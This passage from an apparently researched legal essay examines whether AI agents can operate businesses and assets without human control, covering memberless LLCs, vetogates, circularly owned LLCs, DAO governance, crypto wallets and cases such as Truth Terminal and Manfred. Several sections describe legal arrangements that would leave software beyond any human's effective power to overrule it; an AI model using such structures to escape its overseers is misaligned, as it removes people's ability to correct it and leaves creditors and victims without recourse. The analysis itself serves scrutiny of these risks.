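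The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White drew a different lesson in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They used Roman slavery as evidence that someone or something can bind a principal without being a legal person. They wanted courts to treat software as an agent with a defined authority, so that its actions would bind the user only when they fell within that authority. Their proposal is closer to Ulpian's notices than to the peculium.

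A digital peculium would reduce the bicycle-parts company's liability. If the company gave its AI manager a fund of $10,000 and the software ordered brake pads for $16,000, the company would owe at most $10,000, and less if the Roman deduction applied and the fund had borrowed from the company. The supplier would bear the rest. A thinly funded subsidiary would protect the company similarly, so Pagallo's proposal would be better for suppliers only if it added something subsidiaries often lack, such as a public record of the fund or a minimum size. Limited liability for companies that AI systems run raises similar questions.

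The comparison also fails on incentives. A Roman master could motivate a manager with the prospect of freedom, and could threaten him with beating, chains or sale. These incentives were cruel, and they worked because the manager was a person who wanted freedom and feared pain. Software may pursue goals that its designers set or that emerged in training, but no promise or threat from its owner would clearly motivate it in the same way.

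Surrender has no real equivalent either. A master who surrendered a slave lost him, and the victim gained a worker of some value. A company that handed over a copy of its AI manager could keep running another copy, and the victim would have gained a program that anyone can license. The seventeen copies in Arbel and colleagues' story about home internet raise another problem, because the Roman rules assumed that a judge could find the slave and the fund.

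A slave's fund changed only as fast as ordinary trade, so a master who checked the accounts every few months had some chance of noticing trouble, and a judge could later work out what had gone missing. An AI agent with access to payments could empty its fund within minutes, before its owner or any creditor had reason to look. Capping the owner's loss at the size of the fund would then protect the owner much better than it would protect anyone who had relied on the money.

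The Roman economy also differs from the one that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose influence because institutions no longer need their labour. This weakens part of their argument, because Roman masters needed their slaves' labour and commercial skill but gave them almost no rights in return. Being needed helped some slaves bargain for their freedom, but it did not protect most of them, because their masters could compel the work.

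## Can a company exist with no human members?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that some American statutes allow a business to exist without an owner. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), he defends a claim he first published in 2014, that an LLC could continue after the last of its members, or owners, had left, with its operating agreement binding it to do whatever a program decided. This memberless LLC would differ from a Roman slave's fund, which always belonged to a master, and from the stock in an English wife's shop, which belonged to her husband.

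The company, not the program, would be the legal person, but no human would own the company or have the right to overrule the program from inside it. If Bayern is right, the bans on AI personhood could stay in force even after it stopped being true that every asset belongs to a human or a human-owned body, which is one step in the safeguard argument.

### An agreement that follows a program

American statutes allow great freedom in drafting an operating agreement. The agreement can give final authority to a manager or a committee, or tie the company's acts to an outside event, such as a price passing a certain level. A program's output is such an event if a court could later verify what the output was. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). The program need not be clever. In *Business Law Beyond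 Business* (2021), Bayern notes that a dog could control a company if the agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite for courts to enforce. Bayern replies that courts already enforce vaguer agreements, and that a drafter could make such a contract as definite as necessary.

Bayern and colleagues describe two organisations that might want to have no human members. An online storage service could take payment, rent space from large providers and deal with its customers entirely by fixed rules. The founder of a permanent digital archive might not trust future managers to keep to its mission.

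As long as the founder is the sole member, the software has little independence. If the bicycle-parts company were an LLC, its owner could adopt an agreement like this and rewrite it the next day, since a sole member can normally amend the agreement at will. She could also take the profits whenever she liked. Bayern accepts this, so his argument depends on what happens after the founder leaves.

### When the last member leaves

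LLC statutes must provide for the loss of the last member, because sole owners die. Under New York's statute, a company "is dissolved and its affairs shall be wound up" if "at any time there are no members", but an exception allows a grace period of "one hundred eighty days" or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Bayern and colleagues read this as letting a company go without members for as long as its agreement specifies, which in theory could be a thousand years.

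The rest of New York's exception makes that reading harder to defend. The exception applies if, within the period, the last member's legal representative, typically an executor, agrees to continue the company and admit a new member. The period is therefore a deadline for finding a replacement. If the deadline were a thousand years, a court could well decide that nobody had ever meant to replace the member, and that the company had dissolved on the day the member left.

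Many other states have adopted versions of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law drafted by the Uniform Law Commission. Minnesota's version dissolves a company on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Unlike New York's provision, it does not expressly allow the agreement to set a different period, so lawyers disagree about whether an agreement can override it.

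Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, thinks a company cannot exist with no human members. As Bayern reports his argument, an operating agreement can govern only what the act authorises it to govern, and the act does not authorise it to decide when a company must dissolve. Bayern answers that the act lists the rules an agreement may not change. That list includes some grounds for dissolution but not the 90-day rule. An official comment on a later revision also describes the whole dissolution section, except for dissolution ordered by a court or state officials, as default rules, which apply unless the parties choose otherwise.

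Bayern's reading fits the text better on this point. But the uniform act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of all the members, including a sole member, so once the last member is gone, it is unclear whose agreement keeps the company in existence. Bayern would presumably object that this, too, tries to derive a substantive rule from a definition, which is his answer to several of Scherer's points.

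A company that missed the deadline would be dissolved, but a dissolved LLC keeps its legal personality while it winds up, which means selling its assets, paying its debts and finishing its lawsuits. Bayern notes that this can take years and that people who are not members can carry it out, so software could direct a dissolved company too. This helps his case only a little, because a company that is winding up is supposed to close its business, and one that kept opening warehouses would be breaking the law it relied on to keep existing.

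### Scherer's other objections

Scherer made his case in blog posts in 2017 and a law review article in 2019. Bayern quotes him as saying that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless", because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern points out that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute allows an LLC to go without members temporarily, for 180 days. The definition therefore cannot show that a longer period without members is impossible.

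Scherer also relied on statutes that describe LLCs as managed by members or managers. But the uniform act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so the phrase covers every LLC, including one with no members. He also saw a clue in New York's reference to a manager as "him or her". Bayern replies that companies in New York have managed other companies for decades, and that legislators often use such pronouns for companies too.

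Some states allow LLCs with no members. Virginia's statute provides for an LLC with "no members as of the commencement of its existence", and according to Bayern it sets no default time limit for replacing a last member who leaves. North Carolina deleted its requirement for at least one initial member. These rules help lawyers who register "shelf" companies in advance and keep them until a client needs one. For the same reason, Minnesota's 90-day period starts only after a first member has joined.

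Bayern concedes that a shelf company, which does nothing, is very different from one that trades under the direction of software. Scherer's best argument rests on that difference. A legislature that gave a company 90 or 180 days to find a new member evidently expected it to find one, and judges can reject a literal reading if they consider the result absurd. Bayern says he would not defend a literal reading that led to bad results, but he sees nothing absurd here. In the 1930s, American lawyers could find hardly any statutory authority for a company with a single shareholder, and such companies are now common.

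The two men disagree mainly about whether having no humans in charge is itself a harm that courts should prevent, and less about grammar. Bayern thinks courts should wait for an actual abuse, such as fraud. Other scholars think the risk is too great to wait. Bayern quotes Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who wrote in 2018 that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the idea.

### How the question would reach a court

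Bayern expects any lawsuit to come late, after the company has done business with many people. He imagines a robot that uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company that owns it. He asks what legal wrong the neighbours have suffered, and what would happen if a court declared the company dissolved. The seller could hardly get the house back and also keep the $350,000.

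The neighbours probably have no claim. Dissolution would not undo the sale, because it ends a company's future business but leaves its past contracts valid. The company would sell the house and pay its creditors, and the court would have to find someone to receive any remaining money, perhaps the founder, the founder's heirs or the state. Unlike the neighbours, the heirs and the state therefore have a financial reason to bring the case.

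No court appears to have ruled on an LLC that its founder deliberately left without members so that software could run it. In 2017, Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the British equivalents, and Bayern's 2019 essay argues from statutes and cases about ordinary companies. Courts do hear disputes over companies whose only member has died, but the parties usually want to settle which human takes over.

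### Members who can change nothing

Bayern argues that a court ruling requiring every LLC to have a member would make little difference, because a company can have members who cannot affect what it does.

A company might have no human members if two LLCs were each the only member of the other. Each would have a member on record, but neither would have a human owner, even indirectly. Delaware's corporation statute bars a majority-owned subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, because directors could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes usually contain no such rule.

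A company could also keep human members but make it almost impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, scattered strangers who each accepted a small payment to join, and an agreement that can be changed only if 990 of them approve. Eleven members who object or do not respond are enough to block any change. He calls such hurdles "vetogates", a term from the study of legislatures. A much more modest hurdle is also possible. For example, four friends who all want the software in charge could require unanimity before anyone interfered with it.

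Courts can dissolve an LLC whose members are deadlocked, but they seldom do. A New York appeal court held in 2010 that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company "cannot effectively operate under the operating agreement" to achieve its purpose. If software is running the business smoothly, the company can still operate effectively, so deadlock would not be a ground for dissolving it.

These arrangements remove human control to different degrees. If the four friends changed their minds, they could meet and switch the software off. The 1,000 strangers have the same legal right, but nobody could organise them to use it. Like the inattentive owner, they have legal title without effective control, but they lose control through the company's founding document rather than through gradual neglect. A rule that every LLC must have a member would protect human control only if it also guaranteed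 members some minimum power, such as the right of any one of them to demand the company's closure.

### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

German lawyers have argued about companies without members for more than a century. A GmbH, the German limited liability company, can lose its last member if, for example, it inherits its own shares. In 1915 the jurist Max Hachenburg maintained that such a company could exist indefinitely. Most German scholars now think it can last only for a transitional period before dissolution, partly because it has no body that can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that this reason is much weaker if software can make them.

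Software could not formally direct a GmbH, however, because German law allows only natural persons to be its managing directors. The article mentions doubts about whether that restriction is constitutional, but also notes that Germany's Constitutional Court recently upheld a similar one.

Swiss law is stricter. A Swiss company cannot own all its own shares, even through a subsidiary, since nobody could then vote at the annual shareholders' meeting. A Swiss LLC cannot own all its own capital either. Both must also have at least one human in charge, who cannot delegate the duty to supervise the company. The Swiss part of the article draws on a 2016 paper in which Daniel Häusermann, one of its co-authors, had already answered Bayern.

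Häusermann therefore objects that Bayern's technique depends on features of American law and fails where the law requires a human officer. Software may still run a Swiss company's daily business, but if the director leaves everything to it, a court might hold the director liable for its decisions as if they were the director's own. Bayern and colleagues note that a shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses, which would weaken that threat.

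In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one director who is a natural person. A limited liability partnership needs no directors, only two members, and both may be companies. Those members could agree that the partnership will do whatever a program decides, and Bayern and colleagues see no reason in principle why a court would refuse to enforce the agreement. If the members were British companies, each would still have a human director, one layer further from the partnership's decisions.

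The article also considers what would happen if both members left an LLP at the same moment. No rule closes the partnership automatically. The statute makes a member who knowingly carries on alone for more than six months personally liable for debts, but this LLP would have no such member. The article still describes the arrangement as unstable, because creditors could ask a court to wind the partnership up, and with nobody to sign its accounts it would eventually miss enough filings for the registrar to remove it.

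### Foundations, trusts and human directors

Some legal forms have never had owners. A Swiss foundation, for example, is property that its founder has dedicated to a purpose, and it can run a business. According to Bayern and colleagues, it must have a human board, which the government expects to have at least three members, and the state permanently supervises most foundations. Its purpose must also benefit someone. A foundation that ran software for the public's benefit would probably be valid, but one that kept a program running only for its own sake might fail because it had no beneficiaries.

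An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can take the trustee to court. An American purpose trust exists to achieve an aim, such as maintaining a collection or looking after a pet, and many states let its founder appoint somebody to enforce it. In either kind, the trustee holds legal title to the property and so must be a legal person, which rules out an AI system. A bank or trust company can serve, but such companies have human directors and regulators. If a state allowed an LLC to act as trustee, whether a human controlled the trust would depend on who controlled the LLC.

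Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation to have one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person". This ensures that somebody owes the company duties of care and loyalty and that shareholders can sue that person for breaking them, but not that the director makes any decisions. The requirement also does not apply to LLCs, whose managers can be companies. In states that follow the Model Business Corporation Act, another text written for legislatures to copy, even a corporation can do without a board, as Bayern points out, but only if it has shareholders who agree to this.

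### Why one state may be enough

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state that chartered a company to questions about its internal governance. A Utah court hearing a suit against a Virginia LLC would use Virginia law to decide whether the LLC could lack members. Bayern concludes that his technique needs to work in only one state, because founders could register there and trade everywhere else. English courts also generally recognise a foreign company that exists under the law of the place where it was formed, so a British rule requiring human directors would not keep an American memberless LLC from doing business in Britain.

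Utah's personhood ban would probably not change the result, because the court would be recognising an LLC and not an AI system.

The doctrine covers only relations among a company's members, managers and the company itself. Each state can still apply its own rules on accidents, taxes, licences and consumer protection to companies from elsewhere, so a state could refuse a licence to any firm that failed to name a responsible human. States also sometimes contest the doctrine. California applies some of its own governance rules to companies chartered elsewhere that do most of their business in California, and Delaware's Supreme Court rejected this in the 2005 decision that Bayern cites for the doctrine.

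A single permissive state would also need courts willing to read its statute as Bayern does, or legislators willing to write that reading into law. States can have commercial reasons to do this. Wyoming had them when it passed an LLC law for blockchain organisations known as DAOs, and Delaware has them in proposing a company that an AI agent would manage (Fortune, 2026).

### The company that Manfred is said to own

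On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that an agent called Manfred had formed its own American company. Manfred had reportedly completed the tax authority's form for new businesses, received an employer identification number, opened an insured bank account and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Unchained, ClawBank described this as a first of its kind. The news site Claw Times (2026) wrote, "The LLC belongs to the agent itself."

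Whether that is true depends on who filled three legal roles: the organiser who signed the founding document, the member who owns the LLC, and the contact the tax authority holds responsible. Neither Claw Times nor *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, names anyone in these roles. Manfred's developer, Justice Conder, works through Fraction Software LLC in Kent, Ohio.

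The two accounts conflict about the organiser. According to BlockEden.xyz, no human signed the founding documents. According to Claw Times, no statute stops an AI agent from incorporating a company as long as a human co-signs the initial filing. Neither names the state where the company is registered. If it is Ohio, the developer's own state, the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) applies, under which "one or more persons shall execute articles of organization". Software is not a person, so in that case either a human or a company signed, or the filing was defective.

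The member cannot be Manfred, because a share in an LLC is property and software cannot own property. The member is most likely Conder, his company or somebody else connected with the project. The company may also have no member, which might make it the first real test of Bayern's theory, but Manfred still would not own it. The public filing in Ohio would not settle who the member is, or whether there is one, because the Ohio Revised Code does not require the articles to name the members.

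The tax contact is the easiest role to identify. The Internal Revenue Service requires applicants for a business tax number to name a "responsible party", a human with a taxpayer number who controls the business. BlockEden.xyz reasons that ClawBank either named a human, who would then be the official controller, or gave the tax authority inaccurate information. The business tax number proves little, because the agency's website issues it automatically within seconds and doesn't certify who owns the business. The bank would also have needed a human's identity documents to open the account.

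BlockEden.xyz adds that the company would have to disclose its owners under the federal Corporate Transparency Act, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that duty.

The most plausible explanation is therefore an ordinary LLC with a human or a human-owned company behind it and software handling the paperwork, much like the bicycle-parts company. ClawBank's later publicity fits this. Unchained reports that when ClawBank announced that two of its agents had made a contract over a logo, Conder said he had given them one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Manfred's operating agreement would show who the member is and whether that person can overrule the software, but LLCs do not file these agreements with the state.

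## Do decentralized autonomous organizations remove the need for a human?

A memberless LLC would depend on how judges read a state's company statute. Some founders avoid company law by registering no company and running their business through a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. A DAO keeps its money in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Token holders vote on how to use the money, and the programs carry out the result.

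### How a DAO works

Suppose a token holder wants a DAO to pay a designer $10,000. She writes a proposal and attaches the code for the payment. Holders vote, and a program counts the votes, usually one per token. If the proposal gets enough votes, somebody triggers the code and the treasury program sends the money. No director or bank officer has to approve the payment, and none can refuse it.

One of the largest DAOs, Lido, runs a savings-like service on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum pays rewards to people whose computers check new entries, but each must put up at least 32 Ether (Ethereum's currency), worth more than $99,000 in November 2024. Lido pools smaller sums from its users and passes on 90% of the rewards. The computers' operators, chosen by Lido's token holders, get 5%, and Lido keeps the other 5%, about $50 million a year. These figures come from *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria,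 2024), a federal court ruling that relies on an investor's complaint.

The programs can act only on the blockchain, so people do the rest. Lido had more than 70 employees, including a head of business development and a chief marketing officer. According to Lido, its grants committee pays recipients from a shared wallet that needs approval from four of eight signatories. Lido's *Recap* (2026) explains that by 2026 token holders were also funding foundations, which are ordinary legal entities that publish annual accounts.

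An AI agent could do much of this work, including drafting proposals and writing the code. It could also hold one of the committee's keys, because the blockchain checks only that a signature came from the right key. So whether a DAO needs humans depends less on its programs than on who does the work around them and whether a court can find somebody to hold responsible.

### Ooki DAO and the empty chair

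Until August 2021, an American LLC called bZeroX ran a program on Ethereum that let anyone bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The LLC then transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected this to put the business beyond regulators' reach. The DAO kept collecting fees, and its token holders now controlled the administrator keys, which let them change the code, suspend trading and direct funds.

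The CFTC settled with the LLC and its two founders in September 2022 and sued the DAO, which no one represented in court. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, filed briefs disputing that the law applied to a DAO in this way. Judge William Orrick held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* gives the federal definition of that term as a voluntary group of persons, without a charter, who join by mutual consent to pursue a common objective. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations, so the DAO itself was liable even though it had not registered anywhere.

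In June 2023 Orrick entered judgment against the DAO. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) set a penalty of $643,542, the statutory $214,514 for each of three violations, and barred the DAO from breaking the act again. It also required the DAO and any company hosting its website to take the site down, according to the CFTC (2023). Taking down a website puts the program out of reach of most customers, although the program remains on the blockchain.

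Because nobody defended the case, Orrick accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true. He examined the outside groups' legal arguments, so the ruling carries some weight, but with a defense the court could have tested whether token holders controlled the program.

### Lido DAO and its investors

In the spring of 2023 Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on a cryptocurrency exchange, and in June he sold them at a loss. In December he sued the Lido DAO and four investment firms that had bought its tokens, claiming that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered. Lido did not respond, so the judge, Vince Chhabria, let Samuels notify it through public postings, including *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* on Lido's forum.

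Lido had no procedure for appearing in court. A forum proposal, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, asked token holders to give a Delaware LLC called Dolphin up to 200,000 DAI, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, to hire lawyers. The proposal cited Ooki DAO as a warning because it did not appear in court and lost its websites. The vote ended in July 2024 with 51.2 million tokens in favour. The polling site does not transfer money, so the payment needed separate motions afterwards.

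Dolphin then argued that Lido was just a set of programs that anyone could copy, and that its votes were only polls. Chhabria disagreed, writing that the actions in the complaint were those of "an entity run by people", since Lido held votes, kept a treasury and hired staff.

Chhabria also found that Samuels had plausibly described a general partnership. In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend" to. The investors objected that a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, whereas anyone can buy a token. He replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that founders who built a DAO around tradable tokens had probably done so.

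Three of the investors had to stay in the case. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens and had allegedly guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and said it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels alleged only that it had bought tokens and received some praise from Lido. Samuels could refile that claim with better evidence.

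The November 2024 ruling decided only that the case could go ahead. Law360's running page on the dispute, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023), lists no article after January 2025, when the firm Susman Godfrey asked to help lead the suit.

### What partnership means for people and their AI agents

Each general partner is personally liable for all the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect the whole sum from one partner, who must then pursue the others for their shares. If a DAO with five partners owes its customers $10 million and its treasury is empty, the customers can seek the full amount from the one partner who has a house and savings.

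It is not settled who counts as a partner in a DAO. The CFTC's position, which Ifrah Law quotes, is that token holders join the association when they vote. *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in the Southern District of California, concerned the same DAO under its earlier name, after a hacker stole customers' funds. The court let part of a negligence claim proceed against alleged partners, on a theory that Chhabria describes as broader than Samuels's. Samuels counted as partners only holders with enough tokens to influence decisions, but Chhabria left open that the evidence might show that all token holders were partners. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that someone who became a partner by buying tokens later could face "potentially limitless exposure". Chhabria noted, though, that partners may escape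 liability for what happened before they joined.

An AI agent cannot be a partner, because partners must be persons, but its human principal can. If a retired teacher's agent invests her savings in DAO tokens and votes on every proposal, then by the CFTC's reasoning she has joined an association through votes she never saw. If a court treated the DAO as a partnership, she could lose her house to its debts.

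AI agents without a principal would make things worse for everybody else. A creditor could collect only the tokens such an agent held, so the human partners would have to cover the rest of its share of the debt. If only one human took part, there would be no partnership, because a partnership requires two persons, but a court would probably treat that human as the sole owner, who is equally liable. With no humans or companies, there would be neither a partnership nor an association, and a claimant would have to bring a claim against whoever set up the DAO.

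The partnership rule therefore usually produces somebody to sue, which supports the third step of the safeguard argument, but it supports the fourth much less. The court dismissed Robot Ventures from the case because Samuels alleged only that it had bought tokens, while the firms that took part in governance remained defendants. A cautious investor may conclude from the Lido ruling that it is safest never to vote. Roman masters faced a similar incentive, since a master who ignored his slave's business owed less than one who supervised it.

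### Legal forms made for DAOs

Wyoming offered DAOs limited liability in 2021 by letting them register as a special kind of LLC. Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) requires one or more members and a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers, so a claimant would know where to send a lawsuit. The member requirement seems to rule out Bayern's memberless company, at least at the start. But a company can fill either role, so neither the member nor the agent has to be a human.

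Frost Brown Todd's *Wyoming Paves Way for DAO Legal Company Status* explains that Wyoming's original law let a DAO call itself "member managed" or "algorithmically managed", and treated one that made no choice as member managed. A DAO could choose algorithmic management only if someone could update its programs, according to LexBlog. The wording changed a year later, and the text in Justia's *2022 Wyoming Statutes* (2022) requires the founding document to state how members will manage the DAO and how far the management will be algorithmic. Members therefore formally have a part in management, but this does not stop them from leaving almost everything to software. The founding document may also remove the members' fiduciary duties, the duties of care and loyalty they would otherwise owe.

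Wyoming dissolves a DAO LLC that goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. This rule would dissolve an abandoned organisation, but it may not apply to one whose software keeps trading after its people have left, because an automatic trade is arguably an action.

Wyoming's second form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, has been available since July 2024. It needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It may trade and pay people for their work, but it may not pay out profits as dividends. Members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members, and it can write its rules into blockchain programs. The 100-member minimum does not guarantee human involvement, because companies can be members and, unless the association checks identities, it cannot distinguish 100 members from one person or AI agent with 100 wallets. The decision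 to close a DUNA rests mainly with its members.

A 2022 Marshall Islands law lets a DAO register as an LLC and allows programs to manage it. The law comes closer than Wyoming's to requiring a named human, because registration involves identity checks on founders and on anyone with a large share of the votes. Someone could still avoid the check on large voters by spreading their tokens across many wallets, unless the checks linked those wallets. As with other companies there, a DAO that stops filing its yearly paperwork can lose its registration.

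All three forms replace the partnership's unlimited liability with a cap. The cap removes the investor's reason to stay silent, but also much of the reason to watch what the software does. None of the three forms requires a human to approve any particular decision.

### Who decides in practice

Lido created one billion tokens in 2020, so the 51.2 million cast for Dolphin were about 5% of the total. Lido's rules require 5% in favour, and the proposal exceeded that threshold by little more than a million tokens. Lido's treasury, which doesn't vote, originally held 36% of the tokens. If it still held them all, turnout among the remaining tokens was 8%. The vote was on whether to defend the DAO in court, where a defeat could have led to the loss of its website.

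The founders and early investors had received the other 64%, and Samuels alleged that they and the investment firms still held a majority. Paradigm bought 100 million tokens, nearly twice the number that decided the Dolphin vote. Such concentration is common. In 2022 the blockchain data firm Chainalysis found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power in several major DAOs. Wyoming's default rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes* (2026), also ties each member's interest to the share of digital assets they contributed.

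Low turnout would favour an AI agent that always votes. Reading every proposal is tedious for a person with a small stake but easy for software. A holder with 3% of the tokens has little influence if everyone votes, but supplies more than half of the votes a proposal needs if 5% is enough to pass it.

Nobody can say reliably how many AI agents already vote in DAOs, because a blockchain records which wallet voted and with how many tokens, but not whether a person or a program made the choice. *DAO-AI* (2025) gave an AI voter more than 3,000 past proposals from major DAOs and found that its choices closely matched the actual results. The test was a simulation and the AI held no tokens, so it shows only that an agent could vote much as large holders do without attracting attention.

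Many DAOs also let holders lend their votes to a delegate while keeping legal title to the tokens. The delegate can use AI to decide how to vote, or can be an AI agent that somebody has set up. The holder can cancel the delegation at any time, usually with a single transaction. But most holders don't vote at all, and a holder who never reads the proposals has no particular reason to check how the delegate voted.

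## What does an AI agent have when it controls a cryptocurrency wallet?

An AI agent can spend cryptocurrency by signing with a secret number of the kind it uses to vote in a DAO. No bank has to open an account for it or approve its payments, so the agent has effective control of the coins. It is harder to say who has legal title to them, and whoever does may be unable to get them back.

### Keys and coins

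A cryptocurrency wallet stores the private key, a long random number, for an address on a blockchain. The coins themselves are entries in the blockchain's ledger, each assigned to an address. To make a payment, the wallet's software uses the key to sign an instruction. The computers that maintain the ledger check mathematically that the signature came from the right key and that the address has enough coins. They then record the payment without learning the key or who used it.

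A bank knows its customers, can question an unusual payment and can sometimes reverse one. A blockchain checks only whether a payment is signed with the right key. A thief who copies the key can therefore empty the address, an owner who loses it cannot spend the coins, and a program that has it can spend them as easily as a human can.

A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI agent pay without waiting for human approval, but it doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch them off. For these reasons, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, disputes the frequent claim by companies selling such wallets that the wallets make agents autonomous.

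### Who owns the coins

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, which are rights enforceable by suing, such as a debt. The Law Commission explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that cryptocurrency does not fit easily into either. Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category. The Act does not determine who owns any particular coin.

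*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026, which presumes that a person who controls a digital asset owns it. Evidence can rebut the presumption, according to *An Introduction to the Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill* (2025), published on SPICe Spotlight by the Scottish Parliament's researchers. Because the presumption favours a "person", software that controls a wallet is not presumed to own the assets in it.

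The Uniform Commercial Code, a model for American state laws on commerce, also has a test of control. New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026) reproduces New York's version. A person has control of a digital asset if the system gives that person three things:

- the power to enjoy substantially all of its benefit;
- the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control;
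- a ready way to identify themselves as having these powers, for which a cryptographic key is enough.

The code, in definitions also published by the New York State Senate, defines a "person" as an individual, a company, a government body or another "legal or commercial entity". Software is none of these on any ordinary reading. A human who keeps a copy of the key can therefore have legal control even if the AI agent signs every payment. If only the software can sign, possibly nobody has control under the code.

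The agent has control of the coins, which is different from owning them, so they could still have an owner. Control matters most when two people claim the same coins. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a qualifying purchaser takes the coins free of competing claims. Such a purchaser is, broadly, someone who paid for the coins in good faith and obtained control of them. If a woman's AI agent foolishly sells her coins to such a buyer, she probably cannot recover them.

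Suppose a customer puts $20,000 into the wallet of a trading agent that a developer runs. If she funded the agent to trade for her, the software is her tool and the coins remain hers. But the developer's terms may make the coins his and give her a claim for their value. In his bankruptcy, she would get the coins back if she still owned them, but otherwise she would share whatever is left with his other creditors.

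Donations are more difficult because a gift needs a recipient who can own it, and software cannot. If a stranger sends coins to an AI agent's address, a court could decide that the stranger gave them to the person who deployed the agent, or that the gift failed and the coins still belong to the stranger. The outcome would probably depend on the stranger's messages and the deployer's public statements.

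The coins might also belong to nobody, for example if their owner deliberately gave them up. This is rarer than it sounds, because when an owner dies, the coins pass to heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an AI system that has broken away from its maker and earns money by selling diagnostic software through its own company. The paper concludes that the income essentially belongs to the maker, because the software's value depends entirely on the maker's patents. This reasoning would not apply to coins donated by strangers, because their value does not depend on the patents. A court could also hold the maker strictly liable for what the system does. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists liability for AI agents that hold blockchain assets as an open problem, including how liability should pass from a user to an agent and then to that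 agent's sub-agents.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, became famous for having money. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in Wellington, New Zealand, created it in 2024. According to Arkham (2024), a blockchain data company, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October, people began sending it memecoins, joke tokens used only for speculation. One of them, GOAT, rose sharply in price.

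Ayrey held the wallet throughout this period and decided whether to spend any money the chatbot attracted. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)". He added that Truth Terminal wrote all its own posts, and that he held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him.

Ayrey then set up a foundation and a treasury. CryptoRank's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the bot's wallet and intellectual property, and that the foundation could hire staff and buy the processors that AI systems run on. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes the foundation as a short-term solution and says the eventual aim is to make the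 chatbot an autonomous entity. TBS Graduates' *Meet Truth Terminal*, which draws on BBC reporting, says Ayrey was still setting up the foundation, a non-profit meant to last until governments give AI legal status.

By early 2025 the treasury held more than 500 kinds of donated token, worth about $43 million on paper. CryptoRank warns that selling the tokens would have wrecked most of the projects behind them, so the treasury could not have raised anything close to that sum. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that when the treasury sold some of its Fartcoin tokens, Ayrey arranged a private sale on the condition that the buyer hold them responsibly.

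Headlines about an "AI millionaire" are wrong about the law, because the chatbot owned none of the money. They are also mostly wrong about control, because a man held the key and then handed the assets to a foundation that needed humans to act for it. The chatbot did influence where money went, since strangers gave money because of what it wrote.

### Agents that trade and pay

Other AI agents spend without a human approving each payment, but somebody usually sets the limits. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. After about two weeks, two had made a profit and four had lost money. Nof1 had supplied the funds, written the instructions and chosen the end date, so the gains and losses belonged to Nof1.

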